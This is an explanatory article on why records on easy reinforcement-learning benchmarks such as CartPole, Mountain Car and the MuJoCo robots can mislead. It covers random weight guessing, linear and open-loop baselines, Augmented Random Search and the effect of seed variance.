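# Trivial benchmarks in reinforcement learning: why records on easy tasks persist and how leaderboards mislead

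## What makes a reinforcement-learning benchmark trivial?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers compare methods for doing this on shared test tasks, or benchmarks. They usually justify publishing a new method by showing that it scores higher than earlier ones, or reaches the same score with less practice. These comparisons are useful only if the task is hard enough to tell methods apart. Some popular benchmarks are so easy that a procedure with no learning in it can reach the top score, so a record on them gives little information about the method.

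### CartPole

CartPole goes back to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the task is to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook that sets out the field's definitions, calls the learner and decision maker the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. In CartPole, the agent is the program that chooses the pushes, and the environment is the simulated cart, pole and track.

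At every step, the agent receives an *observation*, which in CartPole consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle changes. The agent then takes one of two *actions*, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and receives a *reward* of +1. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page of the software library that now distributes the task, all four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when it reaches the time limit, which is 200 steps in the original version, CartPole-v0, and 500 in its successor, CartPole-v1.

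The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T,$$

where *T* is the last step. Since CartPole pays one point per step, the return is simply the number of steps the episode lasted, and in the original version it cannot exceed 200. By convention the task counts as solved at an average return of 195, or 475 in the longer version. Brownlee (2005), in *The Pole Balancing Problem*, gives 0.02 seconds as the usual length of a step, so a solved score amounts to just under four seconds of balancing.

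A learning method produces a *policy*, the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* explains that modern policies are mostly functions with adjustable numbers, such as the weights in a neural network. Learning means changing these numbers to increase the expected return.

### What a score is meant to show

A high return shows only that one policy does well on one task, and nobody needs another policy for CartPole. The score is interesting as evidence about the method. If a procedure that knew nothing about carts and poles found a good policy from rewards alone, perhaps it can do the same on tasks where nobody knows the answer. Brownlee points out that the physics of pole balancing is fully known, and that the task tests a learning algorithm only if the experimenter withholds that knowledge.

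In *OpenAI Gym*, the paper on the toolkit that includes CartPole-v0, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) distinguished two measurements. Final performance is the average return once learning has finished. Sample complexity is the amount of practice needed, for instance the number of episodes before the average return passes a threshold. They wanted to stress sample complexity because enough computing power can raise final performance whatever the quality of the algorithm. They acknowledged setting the threshold for each environment "in an ad-hoc way".

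A method is called "state of the art" when no earlier method has a higher average return, or when none passes the threshold in fewer episodes. CartPole caps the return, so every competent method ties on final performance and only the episode count separates them. Whether a low count is an achievement depends on how many episodes a trivial method would need, and a ranking of published methods does not include that number.

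Researchers still use CartPole. *SNAPO* (2026) compared a new training method with two established ones on a version with pushes of variable strength, under the heading "standard RL benchmark", and *Emergent Models* (2026) used CartPole as a minimal test of a controller that reacts to what it observes. *QnRL* (2026), which trained quantum models on the task, justifies the choice on the grounds that the consequences of a push take several steps to show. Brownlee likewise called pole balancing an archetype of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action in a long sequence caused a failure. This is a fair argument for using the task to test methods that judge single actions, but it doesn't apply to methods that judge whole policies by their return, because they don't need to identify which push caused the failure.

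### Three families of tasks

CartPole is one of Gym's *classic control* tasks, in which the policy controls a small simulated machine and observes two to six numbers. The others are Acrobot, Pendulum and two versions of Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to climb a hill. In the *MuJoCo* tasks, named after a physics engine, the policy controls the joints of simulated robots such as Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, usually to make them move forward.

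The Atari 2600 games came into common use through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), a software framework that gives them all the same interface. The agent observes the screen, which is 160 pixels by 210, chooses among the 18 possible inputs of a joystick with one button, and receives the change in the game's score as its reward.

### The ladder of simple policies

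A baseline is a reference method whose score shows how well one can do without the new idea, which a ranking alone does not show. The simplest baselines can be roughly ordered by how much they use of what the environment provides.

A *random-action policy* chooses every action at random, regardless of the observation or the time step. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020), a blog post, reports 2,000 episodes run with such a policy. Most lasted between 10 and 30 steps, and the longest lasted 104.

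A *constant policy* repeats one action for the whole episode. On CartPole, this does worse than random play. Under the equations of motion that Brownlee gives, pushing the cart in one direction from rest tips the pole past 12 degrees in nine steps. In a video game, a constant policy can do reasonably well. Bellemare and colleagues reported the best score that any single action achieved in each Atari game they tested. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, that score was 21.0, compared with 0.0 for random play.

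An *open-loop policy* varies its actions with time but still takes no account of observations, much as a music box plays its tune whoever is in the room. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved MuJoCo robots in this way. Each joint *i* has a desired position at time *t*,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

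with an amplitude $a_i$, a phase $\theta_i(t)$ that advances with time, a shift $\varphi_i$ and an offset $b_i$. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot is doing, so one can compute the whole series of targets in advance; a conventional controller then steers each joint towards its target.

No fixed sequence of pushes can reliably solve CartPole, because the upright pole is unstable and the start is random. Suppose two episodes begin with their poles half a degree apart and receive identical pushes. In the linearised equations, the gap grows roughly exponentially and exceeds 24 degrees after about 60 steps, by which time at least one of the poles must have fallen.

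In *random weight guessing*, the experimenter draws all of a controller's weights at random and scores it without any learning. Unlike a policy that acts at random, the controller chooses its actions based on the observation. In the same blog post, 50 of 2,000 small untrained networks balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, which no coin-flipping episode came near. Coin flipping needs luck at every step, whereas a guessed network needs it only when the weights are drawn, because it then responds consistently to the state of the cart.

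A *linear policy* chooses its action from a weighted sum of the observed quantities, and its weights may come from a guess, a search, a training run or an engineer. Brownlee writes the rule for pole balancing as

$$F = F_m \,\mathrm{sgn}(k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3 \theta + k_4 \dot{\theta}),$$

where *x* is the cart's position, *θ* the pole's angle, a dot marks a rate of change, $F_m$ is the fixed strength of the push, and sgn keeps only the sign of the sum. A positive sum means a push to the right, a negative one a push to the left. Here is the rule at work on a sample starting state from Gymnasium's page, with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 1 picked for illustration:

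| Quantity | Observed value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.036 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Cart velocity | −0.089 | 0.5 | −0.045 |
| Pole angle | −0.056 | 5 | −0.280 |
| Pole angular velocity | −0.063 | 1 | −0.063 |
| Sum | | | −0.384 |

The sum is negative, so the policy pushes the cart left. That makes physical sense because the pole is leaning left and tipping further, and the cart has to get back underneath it. Only the sign of the sum matters, so multiplying all four weights by ten would not change the policy. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) used an equivalent form with eight weights, which computes one sum for each action and takes the action with the larger sum.

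Brownlee notes that the rule fails once the cart is far enough from the centre of the track. The rule also relies on the pole starting upright. A linear controller cannot solve the *Cart-Pole Swing-Up Task*, where it must first swing the pole up, so changing the starting position is enough to make the same system a less trivial benchmark.

### Three senses of "trivial"

Someone who calls a benchmark trivial may mean that a good policy is simple to write down, that good policies are common among random ones, or that a good policy is easy to learn. CartPole is trivial in all three senses, which helps explain why people conflate them, but other tasks are trivial in some senses and not others.

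A policy is simple to write down when a short formula with few parameters earns a high return. Such a formula undermines records that credit the form of the policy, such as a new network architecture, because if four coefficients are enough, a high score cannot show that the task needed anything richer. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) reports that its new type of network saved fewer parameters on CartPole than on tasks with continuous outputs. The authors suspect that this is because choosing between two pushes makes the task resemble binary classification. A simple solution can be useful for other purposes. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) praises CartPole as a benchmark partly because its solution is relatively simple, which is reasonable in work on policies meant for people to read.

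A policy with a short formula may still be hard to find. In Mountain Car, pushing the car in whichever direction it is already rolling builds up enough swing to carry it out of the valley. Oller and colleagues tried 10,000 random linear networks on this task. The best averaged −120.2, close to the solved score of −110, but many got the minimum score, which gives a learner no information about how to improve. Raffin and colleagues list Mountain Car among the seemingly simple problems that advanced methods struggle with. In Freeway, the best learning agent tested by Bellemare and colleagues scored 19.1 after 5,000 training episodes, less than the 21.0 obtained by always repeating one action. A method that reliably finds these policies from scratch therefore shows some ability to explore, even though the policies themselves are simple.

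On some tasks, a random draw of network weights has a fair chance of producing a good policy. Oller and colleagues measure a task's hardness by the share of the weight space that solves it, and on CartPole over 3% of the linear networks they guessed did so. A large share undermines records of *sample complexity*, because random guessing also finds a solution quickly. If a fraction *p* of guesses succeeds, the first success takes 1/*p* guesses on average, or about thirty at 3%. A method's episode count means little unless it is compared with that number multiplied by the episodes needed to test each guess. Training also usually starts from random weights, so a run may begin with a policy that already solves the task, and this lucky draw is then reported as learning.

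A good policy is easy to learn when small changes to a poor policy tend to improve it, so that gradual methods can keep improving without getting stuck. A record on such a task is weak evidence for a new learning rule, because older rules will also find a good policy. When Oller and colleagues sorted their CartPole networks by average score, the scores rose in a smooth curve, and they concluded that many algorithms should find the task easy to learn step by step. This evidence is indirect, because neighboring networks in the sorted list may have quite different weights. Oller and colleagues also leave open how well their analysis predicts how actual algorithms perform.

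Pendulum also gave a smooth curve, although no guessed network came close to solving it. The best averaged −635.3, and the solved score is −140. If the curve is a good guide, Pendulum is easy to learn but too hard to solve by guessing. A lucky guess cannot explain a quick solution, but the particular learning rule may still contribute little to it.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) matched the best sample efficiency of the time on the MuJoCo robot tasks with linear policies. This is evidence that those tasks require neither deep networks nor elaborate learning rules. It does not show that good policies are common there because, as Oller and colleagues point out, the search improves its weights step by step, despite its name. Measuring how common good policies are requires sampling policies at random, without using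 the results of earlier samples to choose later ones.

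## How can random guessing show that a task is too easy?

The idea of testing a benchmark by guessing comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. In the 1990s these networks were hard to train on long sequences. The usual method passes an error signal backwards through time, and the signal fades exponentially, so a network rarely learned that the first element of a sequence determined the answer at the end. Several groups proposed new algorithms and supported them with results on a few small classification tasks. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999, published as a book chapter in 2001), Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio showed that guessing the network's weights at random solved several of those tasks sooner than the new algorithms did.

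### Sequence tasks of the 1990s

The experimenter drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, tested the network on 100 training sequences, and repeated this with fresh weights until a network classified all of them correctly. The sequences were 500 to 600 elements long, longer than in most earlier experiments. The networks that passed also classified at least 99% of a separate test set correctly, so they had not merely fitted the training sequences by luck.

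| Task | Guesses needed, on average | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Latch | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Tomita grammar #1 | 182 | 23,000 to 46,000 training sequences |
| Parity | 2,906 | about 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | about 3,400 trials, with similar error |
| 2-sequence, three informative elements | 68,000 | 2,900 trials |

In the latch problem, the network has to remember one bit through hundreds of steps of noise. The start of the sequence determines its class, which the network must give at the end. The version in the table has only three adjustable numbers: the weight with which a single unit feeds back on itself, and one starting input for each class. Because the range of weights is so wide, their sizes hardly matter, and getting the three signs right is almost enough. If only one of the eight combinations of signs works, a guesser should expect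 to need about eight draws, close to the six that the experiment took.

The parity task asks whether a sequence of 1s and −1s contains an odd number of 1s. The number of guesses required depended heavily on the network's wiring. Guessing took 2,906 tries with a small, fully connected network, but only 250 with a larger one whose hidden units had no connections to themselves. Adding a little noise to the inputs reversed the comparison with the earlier method, even though each guess took about half the computing time of one of that method's trials.

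The 2-sequence problem also requires one bit, but the network must first recognise which of two patterns opened the sequence. Guessing took 718 draws when the pattern was a single number and about 68,000 when it was three arbitrary real numbers. The longer pattern took more draws because the same weights had to recognise it and store the result, and recognition needs more exact values.

Tomita's grammars are simple rules that a string of symbols either obeys or breaks. The first accepts only strings of all 1s. Random guessing took 182 guesses on this task, while the earlier study counted training sequences. Checking one guess may take up to 100 sequences, so 182 guesses use at most 18,200, which is still below the earlier study's range.

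Bengio had co-written the 1994 papers that supplied the earlier figures for latch, parity and 2-sequence, so one of the critics was weakening his own results. His co-authors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, had a competing algorithm. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), they had already called a task trivial if random search in weight space solves it quickly, and had tested their own network on a task that guessing could not solve. Their interest in the outcome matters little because anyone can repeat the test with a few lines of code.

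Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended random guessing as a first check on any new benchmark, and wanted new tasks designed so that simple random search would fail. They did not recommend it as a way to train networks, because they thought realistic tasks would need too many weights, or weights that were too precise, for guessing to find.

### One pole and two poles

In 2008, Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen applied the check to reinforcement learning. They compared CoSyNE, a new method that evolves network weights, with a broad range of other methods on pole balancing, and included random weight guessing to show how hard each version of the task was. A network solved the task if it kept the pole up for 100,000 steps, more than half an hour of simulated time.

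With one pole and full information, guessing succeeded after 199 attempts on average. The adaptive heuristic critic, an established reinforcement-learning method, needed 189,500. Only CoSyNE, with 98, needed fewer than guessing. When the experimenters hid the velocities, so that the network had to infer them from successive positions, guessing needed 8,557 attempts. The three methods that learn to estimate the value of each action still needed more, between 11,000 and 16,000, but the evolutionary methods now needed far fewer than guessing, and CoSyNE needed only 127.

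With a second, shorter pole on the same cart, the count for random guessing rose to 474,329 attempts, while the best learning method needed 895. A low count on this version is informative because a method has to do several hundred times better than chance to get it. Guessing needed slightly fewer attempts, 415,209, when the velocities were also hidden, although hiding them should have made the task harder. Some controllers can keep both poles up by swinging them back and forth without computing a velocity. Under a scoring rule meant to exclude that trick, the count rose to 1,232,296. Changing the scoring rule can therefore change how easy a task is, even when the physics stays the same.

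Gomez and colleagues hoped their results would "help put an end to the use of" the single-pole balancing task, but OpenAI Gym included it eight years later.

### Ten thousand networks per task

Oller and colleagues turned the check into a standard procedure and ran it on Gym's five classic control tasks. For each task they built three kinds of controller: a linear one, a network with one hidden layer of four units, and a network with two such layers. On CartPole these have 8, 24 and 40 weights. For each kind they drew 10,000 sets of weights from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every network then played 20 episodes with its weights fixed, because a single episode may begin from an unusually kind or unkind position. Network *n* gets the average of its 20 returns,

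$$M_n = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{e=1}^{20} S_{n,e},$$

where $S_{n,e}$ is its return in episode *e*.

Random guessing involves no learning, so there is no learning rate to tune. This removes a common source of doubt about comparisons in the field. Oller and colleagues point out that the usual count of episodes to a solution leaves out the episodes the experimenter used to choose settings. Guessing also takes little compute. The full set of runs took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine, and the linear controllers on CartPole took just over three minutes.

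Three plots present the results. One is a histogram of how many networks reached each average score, on a logarithmic scale so that the rare good ones remain visible. For linear networks on CartPole, the bars shrink as the score rises, as expected, but then rise sharply in the last bin, between 195 and 200, partly because of the time limit. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* notes about a similar plot that a network that could balance for 250 steps and one that could balance for 1,000 both land in the final bin.

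In the second plot, the networks run from worst to best, with a curve for their average scores and a dot for each episode. A jump in the curve would suggest that good controllers behave in a distinctly different way from mediocre ones, with few in between. Mountain Car's many minimum scores appear as a long flat stretch. The dots show that some CartPole networks with low averages still had episodes among the best 0.1% of all those recorded, so one perfect episode is weak evidence of a good policy.

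Plotting the variance of each network's return against its average return shows how much the result depends on the starting position. On CartPole, the variance is small for networks with the lowest averages, which fail from every start, and for those with the highest, which always succeed. It is large for the networks in between, which balance the pole from some starts and drop it from others. A learning method has to pass through this middle range, where the return from one episode is weak evidence of whether the last change to the weights was an improvement.

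### How long a guesser has to wait

The histogram gives an estimate of *p*, the probability that a randomly drawn network reaches the solved score. One draw fails with probability $1-p$, and since the draws are independent, *N* draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success in *N* guesses is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N,$$

and the expected wait is $1/p$, as before.

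For linear networks on CartPole, with $p = 0.03$, that is about 33 networks. The chance of success within 100 networks is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95.$$

Half of all guessers would finish within 23 draws. The 3% estimate of *p* is fairly precise, because about 300 successes in 10,000 draws give a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points.

Testing 33 random networks for 20 episodes each takes 660 episodes, but dropping each network once it can no longer pass would take far fewer. To average 195 steps over 20 episodes, a network can fall short of the 200-step limit by at most 100 steps in total, so a single episode shorter than 100 steps rules it out. If every bad network failed in its first episode, the search would need only 52 episodes, 32 for the failures and 20 to confirm the success. Some bad networks last longer, so the real figure lies between 52 and 660. If a learning method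 needs several hundred episodes to solve CartPole, random guessing could have achieved the same result without any learning.

The value of *p* depends on the task, its solved score, its starting positions and the kind of network. The 199 attempts that Gomez and colleagues needed for one pole correspond to a *p* of about 0.5%, a sixth of the later figure. Their networks had to last 100,000 steps from a pole leaning at 4 degrees, and they controlled the strength of each push as well as its direction. The blog post's 2.5% comes from another kind of network, with weights that a software library assigns by default, and from a more lenient test of one episode per network. All three estimates still imply that random guessing needs 200 networks or fewer on average.

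### Five tasks beside their solved scores

The table gives the best average score among the 10,000 networks of each kind. The 99.9th percentile, which only ten of them exceeded, is in brackets. Oller and colleagues derived the solved scores from the public leaderboards of the time.

| Task | Solved score | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 (200.0) | 200.0 (200.0) | 200.0 (200.0) |
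| Mountain Car, continuous | 90 | −0.0 (−0.0) | 44.0 (4.1) | 96.1 (73.5) |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 (−144.2) | −137.7 (−147.6) | −123.3 (−149.2) |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 (−80.5) | −77.3 (−80.2) | −76.0 (−81.4) |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 (−916.7) | −870.4 (−932.5) | −635.3 (−939.5) |

Only CartPole is plainly trivial. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, where the policy also chooses how hard to push, at least one random network with two hidden layers passed the solved score of 90. But the 99.9th percentile score was well below 90, so fewer than one network in a thousand passed. Solving the task by random guessing would therefore take between 1,000 and 10,000 guesses on average, and many learning methods should be quicker.

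On the ordinary Mountain Car task, no network reached −110, the leaderboard score that the paper set as its standard for solving the task. Oller and colleagues nevertheless list it among the tasks that simple networks, or even linear ones, can solve. Their figures support this only if "solve" means getting the car up the hill. Each step subtracts one point and an episode ends after 200 steps, so an average of −120.2 means that the best linear network did get the car up the hill, but about ten steps too slowly to meet the standard.

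Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height, is a similar case. The best score, −72.8, came from a linear network with an extra constant input, and was about 13 steps too slow to count as solved. That result depends on the threshold, though, because roughly one linear network in a thousand would have passed if the solved score were −81. Random guessing failed more clearly on Pendulum, where the best network was almost 500 points short.

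When no network succeeds, the waiting-time formula still gives a lower limit on the average wait. If *p* were 0.03%, the chance of seeing no success in 10,000 draws would be $0.9997^{10000}$, or about 5%. So for each kind of network that never reached the solved score, we can be fairly confident that *p* is below 0.03% and that a guesser would wait more than 3,300 draws on average. The guesser might never succeed, because a network with so few weights may be unable to express a good enough policy.

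The best scores also slightly overstate how good the networks are. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes, while Gym users normally average over 100, and the highest of 10,000 such noisy averages usually belongs to a network that was lucky as well as good. This strengthens the conclusion for Acrobot and Pendulum, where even the highest-scoring network fell short. It makes little difference for CartPole, because hundreds of networks passed.

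### What a failed guess leaves open

A record on a task loses most of its value if random guessing can solve the task. A failure to solve it by guessing is much less informative, because the task may be hard or the guesses may have come from the wrong part of the search space.

Random guessing can fail on an easy task if the weights are drawn from the wrong range. Schmidhuber and colleagues warned that drawing weights from between −0.1 and 0.1 can give very different results from drawing them from between −5 and 5. Oller and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether they used a normal or a uniform distribution, and saw no need to tune the scale. But their linear networks' score of zero on continuous Mountain Car suggests that the scale may matter. The task penalizes effort and rewards the car only at the top of the hill, so a car that barely pushes scores about zero. The simulator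 caps the car's speed at 0.07, so a linear network with a velocity weight of 1 pushes at only about 7% of full strength even at top speed. A much larger weight would produce the known solution, a hard push in the direction of travel, but a standard normal distribution almost never yields a weight that large. In the ordinary version of the task, every push has full strength, and linear networks did climb the hill.

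The form of the network also affects how well guessing works. Oller and colleagues repeated all their runs with a constant extra input, known as a bias, to each unit. Biases are routine in neural networks, but here they generally made the guesses worse. On continuous Mountain Car the best score dropped from 96.1 to 74.2, and guessing no longer solved the task. The network's form can also make guesses better. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019) described a search for network structures that perform a task when all connections share one random weight. Such a network may do well on the first guess, but only because the search has already built the solution into its structure. Guessing is a fair test only if the experimenter fixes the network's form before seeing how well it performs.

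People most often raise network size as a limit of random guessing, but the chance of success depends on the share of the weight space that works, which need not shrink as the network grows. If a task required the right sign on every weight, a network with 8 weights would succeed once in 256 guesses, and one with 40 weights about once in a trillion. On CartPole, though, at least ten of the 10,000 networks with 40 weights got a perfect average, so most of those signs cannot matter.

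Oller and colleagues expected random guessing to fail on tasks with image inputs, such as Atari games, because these need large networks, and planned to handle the image processing separately. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) had already reported results from random guessing with networks that took screen images directly as input and had more than four million weights. On 3 of 13 Atari games, the best random network scored higher than DQN, a well-known deep-learning method. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, one random network scored 3,620 after less than an hour of search, while DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 new starts, so its high score was not just a lucky run.

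These results show that neither size nor image input rules out random guessing. They are weaker evidence that the games are easy. The random search used about a billion frames of play, while DQN used only 200 million. An evolutionary method with roughly the same budget as the random search beat it on all 13 games, by a statistically significant margin on nine. Such and colleagues suggested that the deep-learning methods were doing badly on games that are quite easy. DQN's low score on Frostbite may therefore reflect DQN's weaknesses more than the game's difficulty.

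Guessing also leaves out exploration, in which a learning method uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, drew the same three plots for simulated robot arms that reach for a target. No random network came near the maximum average return on any version. A standard learning algorithm learned some versions quickly, but without extra help it failed on the hardest, a two-jointed arm rewarded only for touching the target. The plots did show that the two-jointed arm was harder than the one-jointed arm, but they did not distinguish a one-metre arm from a longer one, which the algorithm learned more slowly. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) condenses samples of this kind into numerical measures of difficulty, but Nkhumise and colleagues found that these measures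 sometimes ranked the arms in the wrong order.

Sometimes guessing works because of where the guesses start. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) began with language models that had been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They made up to 5,000 copies of a model, changed each copy's weights slightly at random, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods on tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola quote the 2001 chapter but draw a different conclusion from the same kind of result. They attribute the success to pretraining, because they think good solutions are common near the weights of a large pretrained model but rare around small or untrained ones.

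Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned that explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some word fragments over others when writing answers. After the same selection and voting, this did as well as changing the weights on most reasoning tasks, and it raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. The guesses started from a model that had already learned a great deal, so their success does not show that the problems are easy for a learner that starts from nothing, such as the networks that balanced the pole in CartPole.

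## How far do linear and open-loop policies get on simulated robots?

By 2017, the MuJoCo robots were the usual test for continuous control methods, and controlling them looked far harder than balancing a pole on a cart. Each robot has fewer motors than degrees of freedom, and the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. For Humanoid, the largest, the policy receives 376 numbers at every step and must output 17. Researchers had taught these robots to run with deep neural networks, and they mostly credited the networks. Over the next few years, other researchers removed the network, then the gradient-based learning rule, and finally the observations, to see how much of the score would remain.

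### Without a deep network

In 2017, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, kept a standard learning method and replaced the network with something simpler. The method was a natural policy gradient: the robot makes a batch of attempts with random noise added to its actions, and the learning rule shifts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Their linear policy computes the motor commands as

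$$a = Ws + b + \text{noise},$$

where *s* is the list of observations, *W* a matrix of weights and *b* a list of constants. A second, radial-basis policy first turns the observations into a set of random features,

$$y_i = \sin\Big(\tfrac{1}{c}\sum_j P_{ij}\, s_j + \varphi_i\Big),$$

and then applies the same linear formula to the *y*s. The numbers $P_{ij}$ and $\varphi_i$ are random and never change, and *c* sets the scale. Learning adjusts only the final weighted sum, but the sine waves let the policy respond to its observations in a curved way.

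They compared both policies with networks trained by TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a leading gradient method of the time. On Swimmer, a chain of three segments that wriggles through a fluid, the linear policy averaged 366 with its noise switched off, while the network had scored 131. On the other five robots, the linear policy came within 14% of the network. The radial-basis policy beat the network on five of the six. The network scores came from the Gym website, and each simple policy had only three training runs, so small differences mean little. The results still clearly show that these scores did not require a deep network.

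Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that the policies were fragile. Every episode starts with the robot in nearly the same position, and in most of the tasks it ends as soon as the robot falls. A policy therefore only has to work in the narrow range of situations that one repeated gait passes through. Their walker walked well from an upright start, but it fell after a small push and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading. The narrow range of situations may help explain why linear policies did so well, because a weighted sum can approximate a more complicated rule over such a range.

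In harder versions of the tasks, some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground or the swimmer facing the wrong way, and a fall no longer ended the episode. On the modified walker task, a radial-basis policy with 500 features did best and a deep network came second. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. The wider range of starting positions revealed differences between policies that had scored nearly the same on the standard task. Training with this wider range also made the robots better at withstanding pushes.

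### Without gradients

Also in 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the learning rule instead. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, they randomly changed all of a network's weights, ran the changed networks, and moved the weights towards the changes that had earned high returns. This method matched TRPO on the MuJoCo tasks with at most ten times as much data. In 2018, Mania and colleagues combined the two simplifications in Augmented Random Search (ARS), which searches randomly for the weights of a linear policy.

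The policy is a matrix *M* with one row for each motor and one column for each observation, and all its entries start at zero. In round *j*, the search draws *N* random matrices $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ of the same shape, with entries from the standard normal distribution. Each one is a direction in which the weights could move. For each direction, the robot runs one episode with the weights $M_j + \nu\delta_k$ and another with $M_j - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the two returns are $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$, the basic version of the search updates the weights by

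$$M_{j+1} = M_j + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose one direction gives returns of 1,200 and 900, and another gives 900 and 880. The weights move fifteen times as far along the first direction as along the second. Like other methods that judge whole policies, the search needs nothing from an episode except its return.

The full method changes the formula to

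$$M_{j+1} = M_j + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k \in B}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k.$$

The new quantity $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update. Returns vary more as training goes on, because a small change to the policy weights can make a fast runner fall. Without the division by $\sigma_R$, the steps on Humanoid would have been a thousand times larger by round 300 than at the start.

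The sum now runs over a smaller set of directions, *B*. To choose them, the search ranks all *N* directions by the better of their two returns and keeps the best *b*, which drops directions where both episodes went badly. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, this cut the episodes needed to reach a target score from 89,600 to 24,000.

The remaining addition normalizes the observations, so it does not appear in the update. The policy takes each observed quantity, subtracts its average so far, and divides by its standard deviation so far. Otherwise, a quantity that ranges from 90 to 100 would influence the actions far more than one that ranges from −1 to 1, and the same random change to a weight would affect the actions far more for the first quantity than for the second. Mania and colleagues could not train Humanoid without this step.

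They compared ARS with published results for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the successor to TRPO, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses old experience to learn from fewer steps. Both train deep networks. The table shows some of the average returns after a given number of simulator steps.

| Task | Steps | ARS | Deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 110 (PPO) |
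| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | about 2,300 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | about 3,500 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 (SAC) |

Linear policies won some of these comparisons and lost others, sometimes by a wide margin. The figures for the deep methods are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs. With the best settings they tried, ARS reached 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid, higher than any result they knew of. ARS also needed little computation. Half of 100 runs on Humanoid reached an average return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on a single 48-core machine.

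### A hundred seeds and a reviewer's objection

The ARS results in the table are averages over three runs with different seeds, as was normal in the field. A seed is the number that determines a run's random events. ARS needs little computation, so Mania and colleagues could repeat the test with 100 new seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only about 20% did. Some of the other runs needed more time, while others settled into a poor way of moving. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

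The Walker2d result shows how misleading three seeds can be. All three of the original runs reached the target score, but at a success rate of 20%, the chance of that is only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. The settings probably suited those seeds, because they were chosen using the same three runs.

*Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the version that Mania, Guy and Recht published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2018, puts more weight on this result. It argues that the field's usual tests are too lenient, because ARS looks as good as the best methods under them and worse under stricter ones. Two of the three reviewers were enthusiastic, according to the reports released with the paper (NIPS, 2018). The third objected that the results would count against the tasks only if "vanilla random policies reach near RL performance", whereas ARS was an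 algorithm adjusted to each problem. That reviewer argued that custom-made methods often do well on the problem they were made for, and that the value of the complex methods lies in their generality.

The objection is fair against the speed comparisons, which used different versions of ARS and different settings on different robots. It is weaker against the claim that good linear policies exist, because a policy is still a single matrix of weights however much tuning went into finding it. The plainest version of ARS, which only divides by $\sigma_R$, reached the target scores on five of the six robots, although it took 392,000 episodes on Walker2d.

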